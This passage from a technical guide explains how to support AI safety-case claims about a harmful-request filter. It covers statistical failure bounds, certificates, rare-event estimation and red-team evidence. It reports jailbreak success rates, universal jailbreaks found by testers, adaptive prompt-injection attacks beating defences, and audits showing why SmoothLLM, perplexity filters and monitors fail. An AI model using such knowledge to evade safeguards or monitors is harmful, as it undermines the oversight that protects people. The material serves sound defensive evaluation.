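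gRoMA's allowance for error has its own problem. With 100 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−0.5), or 61%, as the highest possible chance that the average overshoots by more than the margin. Levy and colleagues report a chance below 0.16%. They get this by assuming that all the scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, a range they estimated from the scores themselves. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that the scores can never leave.

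The margin is also far too wide for the purpose. Aeroplanes scored 99.91%, so with a margin of 5 points the failure rate could be as high as about 5.1%. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples it takes to support a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years, and RoMA would have to run the classifier many times on each image. With the exact binomial bound, 4.6 billion tests without a failure would be enough.

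*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the main evidence for RoMA's accuracy. It compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up the whole input space and calculates the true failure rate. On the six small networks where Exact Count finished within a day, RoMA was within 1 percentage point of the true rate. But those rates ranged from about 11% to 95%, and running 1,000 tests and counting the failures would also measure such rates well. An error of 1 percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate on four of the six networks, which a reliable upper bound would rarely do. Exact Count ran out of time on all five of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

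RoMA could still help a developer compare two models or find a weak category. A safety case should describe RoMA's results as estimates, and should not use them to support claims of failure rates much lower than the developer could have measured by counting failures directly.

### A certificate for many thresholds at once

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses random sampling without fitting a curve. For each input in a large random sample, the method records the classifier's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest changed input that gets a different answer. A separate program finds this distance. The method then looks for confident answers that a small change to the input can reverse.

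If no input in the sample has both a confidence of at least 90% and a distance below 0.1, the theorem limits how common such inputs can be in the whole distribution. The limit holds for every combination of confidence and distance thresholds at once, so a developer can choose the thresholds after seeing the results. Choosing them this way would invalidate the confidence level of an ordinary binomial bound.

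This freedom requires many more tests. Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 images to show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs are both confident and fragile. For a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance, about 46,000 tests without a failure would be enough. If only 1% of answers reach the chosen confidence, the limit of 1 in 10,000 inputs becomes a limit of 1 in 100 among those answers. Lowering that limit to the filter's 1 in 3,000 would take more than 30 million tests.

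The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network. The largest network Blohm and colleagues tested had about 9.5 million parameters, and certifying the version whose training included attacks took about five hours. They ran 230 trials on 40 networks and checked each guarantee against 10,000 separate test images. The guarantee appeared to hold in 211 trials, or 92%, although in theory it should hold in 99%. They created their samples by adding noise to a limited set of images, and they suspect these samples differed from the test images.

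The meaning of the certificate also depends on the program that measures distance. If that program is an attack rather than a formal verifier, a better attack might find a smaller change that makes the model fail. The bound then covers only what that particular attack would find on new inputs, which is a weaker claim than robustness.

### Bayesian estimates

A binomial bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before testing. Updating the prior with the test results gives the probability that the rate is below the limit, which a confidence level does not provide.

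If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the answer is almost the same as before. After 9,000 clean tests, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1 in 3,000. A more optimistic prior has the same effect as extra clean tests. Suppose the prior is worth 6,000 clean tests, so the assessor is already 86% sure that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests. The assessor then needs only about 3,000 real clean tests to reach 95%. Two thirds of the evidence is the assessor's opinion, so a reviewer should ask what that opinion is based on.

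For very low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this influence. The assessor states one modest belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the filter misses at most 1 in 30,000 dangerous requests. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of the probability lies just above the limit of 1 in 3,000, where clean tests do least to rule it out. The company then needs about 5,200 clean tests to reach 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the company needs about 9,800, which is more than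 the binomial bound requires.

The result also depends on which prior belief the assessor states. An assessor who is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 3,000, and assumes nothing else about it, can never become more than 80% sure, however many tests the system passes. This is because the worst prior consistent with that belief puts all the probability at the limit or just above it, and passing tests cannot distinguish between two rates that close.

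*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that uses a set of priors instead of a single one and reports the range of results. Suppose three assessors have priors equivalent to 0, 3,000 and 6,000 clean tests. After 3,000 real clean tests, their 95% bounds on the failure rate are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000. The width of this range shows how much of the conclusion comes from the assessors' prior opinions.

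HIP-LLM also divides requests into domains and subdomains and weights each by its share of the operational profile, the distribution of requests the system receives in use. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, so tests of Python programming affect the estimate for C++. For the filter, results on requests about explosives could inform the estimate for requests about poisons. This reduces the number of tests needed if the filter handles the two similarly, but otherwise it misleads the assessor.

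The result can be a failure rate or the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The method therefore doesn't suit agents or long conversations, in which an early mistake can cause later ones.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Some of a language model's harmful answers are so rare that a few samples will miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five downloadable models 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question. For Olmo 3, the safest of the five,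 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These figures do not invalidate the company's 9,000 tests. If the company draws each request at random and samples one answer with the settings customers get, the count includes rare answers in the right proportion. But the count is weak evidence about any particular request.

Measuring the failure rate for every request by brute force took Angell and colleagues more than 3 million answers per model. They reduced the work with importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the change. To make the unsafe version, they add a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then multiply each harmful answer's contribution by

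(its probability under the original model) ÷ (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence in a sample from the unsafe version then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. About 250 of 500 such samples contain the answer, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the company had drawn the 500 samples from the original model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

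Angell and colleagues matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The brute-force results can't confirm much lower estimates, because 10,000 answers without a failure only show that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

The method is unbiased, so its errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a single result can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model has a second harmful answer, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the unsafe version gives only once in a million tries. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss it, giving an estimate of half the true rate. About once in 2,000 runs, the answer will appear and count as 100 failures, giving an estimate of 20%. Angell and colleagues make such mismatches between the two models less likely by mixing the original model's probabilities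 into the unsafe version, but the result is still an estimate. The company also needs access to the model's internals.

A question's wording adds further uncertainty. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore use estimates for many questions to predict the average and worst results on new ones. They predict the worst results using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

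Jones and colleagues (2025) had already used this kind of extrapolation to forecast rare behaviour after deployment from a much smaller evaluation. Suppose the most dangerous question in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing harm, and the most dangerous in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the most dangerous in a set of 10,000 will have a 1 in 10,000 chance. This spares the developer most of the testing, but the forecast fails if customers ask a kind of question missing from the small set. Angell and colleagues add that Jones and colleagues relied on hand-made stand-ins for each question's risk, which Angell and colleagues' estimates can replace.

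Even lower probabilities are harder to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using models with one, two or four layers. An event occurs when the model's most likely next token is a specific one. Importance sampling over the input text often found no input that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as zero.

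The paper's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten states passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the final probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the states that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest. It uses a distribution fitted to the model's internal activity, so a poor fit can make the estimate wrong.

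Parulekar and Liu compared this method with an older one that tends to overestimate. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method was more accurate for two of the three models and about as accurate for the third. The older method could do better when they penalised underestimates more heavily, so they suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer it. But even a method that tends to overestimate can be too low in a particular case, and without a confidence level there is no stated limit on how often that happens, so its results are not upper bounds.

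## Adding attack tests and comparing what each kind of evidence promises

Random tests give an upper bound on the assistant's average failure rate over the requests it receives. Even a very low average may offer little protection against an attacker, who chooses the requests and can keep trying after each refusal. Companies therefore also pay people to try to get past the safeguards.

### Repeated attempts

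If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The company allows its filter to miss 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests. At that rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through in 3,000 tries, and a 95% chance in 9,000. Lowering the chance over 3,000 tries to 5% would require a filter that misses only about 1 attack in 58,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 175,000 tests with no misses.

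The company also expected only 3,000 dangerous requests a month from all its customers together. One determined person could send that many in a few days and double the expected number of harmful answers.

Success rates against current models are often much higher than 1 in 3,000. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time, and those for biological weapons 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts for chemical weapons and 24 for biological weapons. In Gray Swan's November contest, success rates against 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Under the same assumption, an even chance would take 231 attempts at the lowest rate and 6 at the highest.

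Some developers now score models over repeated attacks. In the multi-turn conversation tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing *n* attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI tested the model alone in these tests, without the classifiers that surround it in the product.

### When tries are not independent

The formula is roughly right when an attacker repeats a request and the model samples a new answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 risky prompts on four models, first three times each and then up to 100. For every model, fewer prompts got through the longer test without a failure, so some of the earlier refusals were luck. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and warns that margins of error will be too narrow if repeated answers are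 correlated.

Repeated attempts to get past a filter are often related. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, someone who repeats a blocked request 3,000 times has in effect tried once. Rewording the request gives them another chance, though perhaps a small one. But people learn from refusals, so their 200th attempt may be far more likely to work than their first. Once a request works, it will probably work again for the person who found it and anyone they send it to. If 500 people copy it, the assistant may give 500 harmful answers, even though the filter is no worse at catching newly written requests.

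An attacker's chance of success also depends on skill. In one set of contest results, Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them broke a model. Many of the others may have given up early, but the successes were probably also concentrated among the more skilled participants. If so, the average rate overstates the threat from most people and understates the threat from the most skilled.

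A company can also limit the number of tries, for example by closing an account after five blocked dangerous requests. Someone with one account then has about a 1 in 600 chance of success and needs 600 accounts to make 3,000 tries. The protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

### What attack tests have found

An unsuccessful attack shows only that the testers did not break the system with the time and access they had, so a safety case should report their effort and access along with the outcome.

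Anthropic has run several bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to break the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole field of harmful requests, and try it on a set of target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results for four versions of the system. Participants testing the newest version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, had eight target questions. They made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw, a method that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that did this for all eight.

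Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four because the newest version had the fewest serious flaws per attempt. One flaw in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence for that ranking. The previous version had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one flaw or none about 48% of the time, so the newest version may be no harder to break.

No bounty participant found a single method that got the previous version to answer all the bounty's questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A safety case based only on the bounty would have missed these jailbreaks.

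Even the number of hours is uncertain. For Anthropic's first programme, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

Specialists can be much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5 before its launch in 2026 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified in separate outside campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI blocked those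 attacks, but weak evidence that a new search for jailbreaks would fail.

Davies said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the institute's testers had broken every model they tried. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Safeguards have clearly improved, but the comparison is rough because the team broke the first model with an attack that was already public, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it.

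Davies also describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company whose claim covers all serious harm therefore can't rely on the biological result alone.

Testers who only replay known attacks can badly overestimate a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reimplemented and tested two defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Both defences work only by changing the prompt, so the gap could be smaller for trained classifiers, but fixed attacks alone cannot show whether it is.

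Some testers measure attack effort in money. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### From attackers' effort to a risk estimate

To decide whether to deploy, a company needs to know how much harm to expect, not just that an attack took six hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate expected harm from the effort an attack takes. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the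 risk above a threshold, such as a number of expected deaths a year.

The developer proceeds in five steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many each person has obtained after each hour of work.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans. A second red team measures this by trying to get around the identity checks.
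4. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist and how likely they are to succeed. Tests of the unprotected model show how much it would help them.
5. An "uplift model" adds the time spent evading safeguards to each attempt, then compares the risk with what it would be if nobody deployed the assistant.

The annual risk in each situation is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

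where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Novices make 10 attempts a year, and each success kills 100 people. Only those who complete the work can succeed, and they have a 10% chance. The work takes 120 days without AI and 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days.

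| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.5 | 50 |

The protected assistant adds 3 expected deaths a year, while the unprotected one adds 48. But if 10% of novices would persist for 90 days, instead of 5%, the protected assistant adds 8. The red team cannot measure persistence, so this part of the result depends on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than no model.

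Their formula for the risk with no assistant needs correcting before use, because it contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that an assistant with safeguards could never add risk. In the example, the added risk would be 5 − 50 = −45, or 45 fewer deaths a year.

The estimate also depends on who does the testing. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more competent on average than novices, have at least as many resources and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer must not train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the routine patching that would also happen in deployment. Otherwise the safeguards would perform better against the red team than against other attackers.

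A universal jailbreak could quickly make the estimate obsolete, because an attacker who has one can get every further answer with little extra effort. If someone published one, the 60 days spent on evasion might shrink to an hour, and the risk would rise towards its level without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after launch. If it finds that the risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

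In the simulation of a complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to carry out their plans. One month was therefore soon enough, but both figures depend on the simulated example. The method does not suit harms that take only a few days or a few requests. The company in the running example counts a single harmful answer as a failure, so it could not use this method for its main claim, but it could use it for a separate claim about novices who need dozens of answers over several weeks.

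### Four kinds of evidence compared

The earlier sections on formal verification, randomized smoothing and sampling explain how to compute each certificate. The table compares what each certificate covers with what attack tests cover. Conformal risk control belongs with the sampling bounds.

| | Formal proof | Smoothing | Sampling bound | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Every input in a stated set, or every answer to one prompt | Every change to one input within a radius | Requests from the sampled distribution, on average | Only the inputs that testers tried |
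| **Source of chance** | None for a set of inputs; the model's choice of tokens for a prompt | The noise that the developer adds | The random choice of test requests | Which people tested and what they thought of, with no known probabilities |
| **Attacker** | Anyone who stays within the set | Anyone who stays within the radius | Only attackers who behave like those in the sample | The testers themselves, and by argument people with less skill, time and access |
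| **System** | The verified network, often one small part of the product | The smoothed classifier, including its vote | Whatever the company tested, which can be the whole product | Whatever the testers attacked, which can be the whole product |
| **What voids it** | New weights, a bug in the verifier, rounding errors | Deploying the original network without the noise and vote | Different requests, related tests, a judge that misses failures | A new attack method, a change to the safeguards |
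| **What a regulator can recompute** | The whole proof, if it has the weights and the property | The vote and the radius, with fresh noise | The bound from the counts, and the counts from a fresh sample | Each successful attack, but not the search that found nothing |

The main reason to keep attack tests apart from sampling bounds is that the attacks have no known probabilities. The 198,000 attempts, which found one serious flaw, were not drawn at random from the attacks the product will face. They were also not independent, because participants built on their own earlier attempts. The company therefore can't justify the bound that a random sample would give, which is a failure rate of at most 1 in 42,000 with 95% confidence.

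It is also easy to attribute attack test results to the wrong system. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. An early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, while every version with full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all even without the classifiers. If a safety case gave only the model's name, readers could not tell which result applied.

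The date matters as well. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

### What the company may write

Suppose the company has verified the small classifier in its filter on 500 dangerous requests. It has also built a smoothed version of this classifier by adding noise to the requests' embeddings. It has run 9,000 independent random tests without a miss and paid 20 people to attack the website for 50 hours each, without success.

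| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal proof** | "For each of these 500 requests, the small classifier returns 'dangerous' for every embedding in the stated box." | "The filter blocks every rewording of these 500 requests." |
| **Smoothing** | "The smoothed classifier's verdict on this request stays 'dangerous' if its embedding moves by less than 0.5. The method has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for a request." | "The filter stops 99.9% of attacks." |
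| **Sampling bound** | "With 95% confidence, the filter misses at most 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests from the distribution we sampled." | "An attacker has at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting past the filter." |
| **Attack tests** | "Twenty paid testers each spent 50 hours attacking this version through the website, and none obtained a seriously harmful answer." | "Breaking the filter takes more than 1,000 hours." |

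The first overstatement leaves out the large model that produces the embeddings, and that model could place a reworded request outside the box. The second treats the method's chance of error as the share of attacks that fail. The third applies an average over sampled requests to an attacker who chooses each request and can try thousands of times.

The claim about 1,000 hours is wrong because no tester worked for more than 50. Adding up everyone's hours also hides how quickly one good attacker can succeed. In Anthropic's programme, testers worked 1,736 hours in total, but the person who found the serious flaw needed 30.

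### Claims that need two kinds of evidence

The company can support its claim about customers mainly with the sampling bound, together with its arguments about ordinary requests and the share of dangerous ones. But the claim includes customers who reword a request after a refusal, and a sample collected before launch may contain too few reworded requests. Testers can supply realistic ones, and the company should include them in the sample in a proportion it can justify.

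To claim that a certain share of future requests will keep their verdict under small changes, a safety case needs both a certificate for each test request and a random sample of requests.

Suppose the company instead wants to claim that attackers cannot get past the filter by altering a request. A proof or smoothing certificate can cover small alterations, but the company also needs attack tests for larger ones. Even then, it can claim only that no attack succeeded at the level of effort tested.

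For persistent attackers, the company needs attack tests of the safeguards and separate evidence that bans limit the number of tries, because a low success rate per try gives little assurance against someone who can open a new account every few minutes.

Testers should also attack inside the region that a certificate covers. No attack there should succeed if the certificate is true, so any success needs an explanation. If the attack breaks a smoothing certificate, the certificate might be one of the rare false ones that the method allows. If it breaks a formal proof, the verifier made a mistake, rounding changed the result, or the company deployed a different system from the one it verified. The company should not cite the certificate again until it knows the cause.

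## Recording and testing the assumptions

Every claim the company can make about its filter depends on assumptions. For example, "the filter misses at most 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests" is true only if the people who read the answers recognise harmful ones. A safety case should list each assumption separately, in a form that someone could show to be false.

### What an entry contains

"Our reviewers are reliable" is a poor entry because no particular result would refute it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several published doubts about safety cases have the same fault and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A better entry is "Our reviewers mark at least 80% of seriously harmful answers as harmful", because the company can test it. Each entry needs six things:

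- the statement
- the reason for believing it
- a test that could refute it, and the result that would count as failure
- the effect on the claim if it is false
- the person who watches it
- the date or event at which it expires

Sorting the entries by kind helps because the company checks each kind differently. Some are mathematical conditions. The binomial bound, for instance, needs independent tests and a stopping plan fixed in advance, and the company can meet both conditions through the test's design. Simple arithmetic can also rule out a certificate before anyone runs a test. For example, a defence that takes a vote among noisy copies of a prompt needs at least six copies, because even a unanimous vote among five is not enough to establish, with the usual two-sided 95% interval, that most copies would agree.

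Other assumptions are about the world, such as the assumption that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous. These can become false even if the company changes nothing, so each one needs someone to monitor it and an early expiry date.

The remaining assumptions concern the exact system tested: the model's weights, its hidden instructions (the system prompt), the decoding settings, the tools it can use, the filters and the judge. The company can store a digital fingerprint of each file and automatically compare it with that of the deployed version. The BEAVER experiments showed that even a change in the decoding settings can reverse a verdict.

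SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that attacks are fragile, but only experiments can show whether real attacks are. People can easily mistake an empirical assumption like this for a purely mathematical condition.

### An audit of six jailbreak defences

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran experiments of this kind on six defences. Before inspecting the results, they wrote down the assumption each defence relies on and their prediction of what the data would look like if that assumption were false. They used six downloadable models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and a separate set of four-turn conversations, which gave 13,800 records. The prompts are fluent text that hides a harmful request in a role-play or an imagined scenario, so they contain no gibberish suffix for a defence to damage or remove.

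Without a defence, the single prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. The percentages in the first four rows are success rates with the defence in place.

| Defence | Assumption | Predicted sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothLLM** | The attack is in a suffix that breaks when a few characters change | Success rate no lower than without the defence | 15.2% |
| **Erase-and-Check** | Erasing the end of the prompt exposes a plain harmful request | Same success rate however much text it erases | 13.2% after erasing 10%, 30% or 50% |
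| **Self-Denoised Smoothing**, which hides words and has the model fill them in | Filling in the words removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack, so results follow its own tendency to refuse | 10.7% |
| **Semantic Smoothing**, which rewords the prompt | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | Success rate no lower than without the defence | 16.0% |
| **Perplexity filter**, which looks for improbable text | Attacks look statistically unusual | Almost no detections at any threshold | 0 detections in 3,000 records |
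| **Sequential monitor**, which adds up suspicion over a conversation | Suspicion rises once an attack begins | Alarms are rare, late or no better than chance | Alarms in 12% of successful attacks |

The perplexity result is the most convincing because it directly tests the assumption that attacks look unusual, and these did not. The filter's inventors had already warned that it misses prompts written by people.

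The evidence for Erase-and-Check is weaker. Its success rate would also stay flat if its safety filter were bad at recognising harmful requests. For comparison, Pratap and colleagues could have run some suffix attacks, which the defence should stop. They did not, so it is hard to tell whether the assumption is false or the defence was badly installed.

One result partly contradicts its prediction. The success rate against the model Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, which is very unlikely to be chance. Pratap and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and still count the prediction as confirmed. The test would have been better if they had said beforehand how large a fall would refute the prediction.

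The averages also depend on only two models, Granite and Phi-4. The other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so no defence could improve them. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate against Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues conclude that a defence can do harm, and report a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce such a difference. But they made 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance. The measurements are also noisy. With Erase-and-Check, the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%, but Erase-and-Check as published can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so it cannot have caused the rise.

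The monitor's developers didn't specify how suspicion should trigger an alarm, so the auditors chose a rule, and their result applies to the monitor with that rule. They also report false alarms in 15% of conversations without a successful jailbreak, but these appear to have been failed attacks, and a warning about a failed attack is not clearly a mistake. The auditors did not run the conversations without the monitor, so the data don't show how much it helped.

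None of the attackers knew which defence they faced or adapted to it. This does not weaken the evidence that the assumptions fail, since an attacker who adapts should do at least as well. But if a defence had passed, the result would be little evidence that it could withstand attackers who study it first.

The most useful finding for a company may be that DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-turn prompt, but 75.7% of the four-turn attacks on it succeeded. Pratap and colleagues therefore recommend trying at least one kind of multi-turn attack before relying on any defence.

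### Judges that miss harmful answers

The audit used an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, and people checked some of its labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including this one, with human labels on answers to jailbreak attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. The set contained only answers that another judge had flagged, so the result is weak evidence of how many harmful answers a judge misses overall. But accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, so a company should measure its judge on answers from its own system.

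Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The share of all answers it flags is then

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged share.

Suppose the company's reviewers catch 90% of harmful answers, and a specialist checks every flag, so that *f* is zero. If the filter fails on 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests, the reviewers will flag only 1 in 3,333. The company's 9,000 clean tests show that flags are rarer than 1 in 3,000, and therefore only that failures are rarer than 1 in 2,700. This misses the target, so the company needs about 10,000 clean tests.

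The 90% catch rate is an estimate. Suppose the reviewers caught 90 of 100 known harmful answers hidden among the test answers. The company wants 95% confidence overall, so it can allow a 1% chance of error for the catch rate and 4% for the tests. It can then be 99% confident that the reviewers catch at least 80% of harmful answers, and it needs about 12,100 clean tests. If the reviewers had caught 900 out of 1,000, it would need about 11,000.

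False alarms cause more trouble if nobody checks the flags. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), an automated judge missed only 3 of 366 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe ones, or 2.3%. Even a judge this good would raise about 200 false alarms in 9,000 tests of a perfect filter. A filter that failed on 1 in 3,000 requests would add only about three flags. Even if the company knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, a perfect filter would need about 600,000 tests for a 50% chance of passing. The company would not know them exactly, because with 258 safe answers the uncertainty in the false alarm rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 28 times the failure rate the company wants to rule out. Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a failure rate of 25%, where the method is much more practical.

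Reviewers of a safety case should check how the developer calculated the miss rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a miss rate of 9.6% for a judge, calculated by dividing the 26 harmful answers the judge missed by all 270 answers in the sample. The correct denominator is the number of harmful answers, about 195 based on the other published figures, which gives a miss rate of about 13%.

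Human labels can also hide the judge's misses. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful answers, of which human labellers recognise 80. The judge catches 76 of those and 4 of the 20 subtle ones that the labellers overlooked. Its measured catch rate is 76 out of 80, or 95%, but its true rate is 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for human error, but the correction works only if people and the judge make mistakes independently, and here they tend to miss the same answers.

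A judge can also detect a problem that is never counted. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. People found 23 defects in 100 conversations, none of which the automated check had flagged. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the notes. Correcting for the judge's misses cannot help here, because zero flags multiplied by any factor is still zero. Hiding known harmful answers among the tests would have exposed the fault if someone had traced them through to the final count.

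### Tests that resemble each other

Many test sets consist of a few templates with the details changed, so the tests are not independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula from survey statistics for how much evidence this costs. If each template produces *m* prompts and their results have correlation *ρ*, divide the number of prompts by

1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1).

The table applies this to 9,000 clean tests made from 90 templates, with 100 prompts each.

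| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent tests | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.01 | about 4,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.1 | about 830 | 1 in 280 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 in 30 |

Writing more templates is much more efficient than writing more prompts per template. With a correlation of 0.1, the company would need 98,100 prompts at 100 per template to match 9,000 independent tests, but only 9,900 at two per template.

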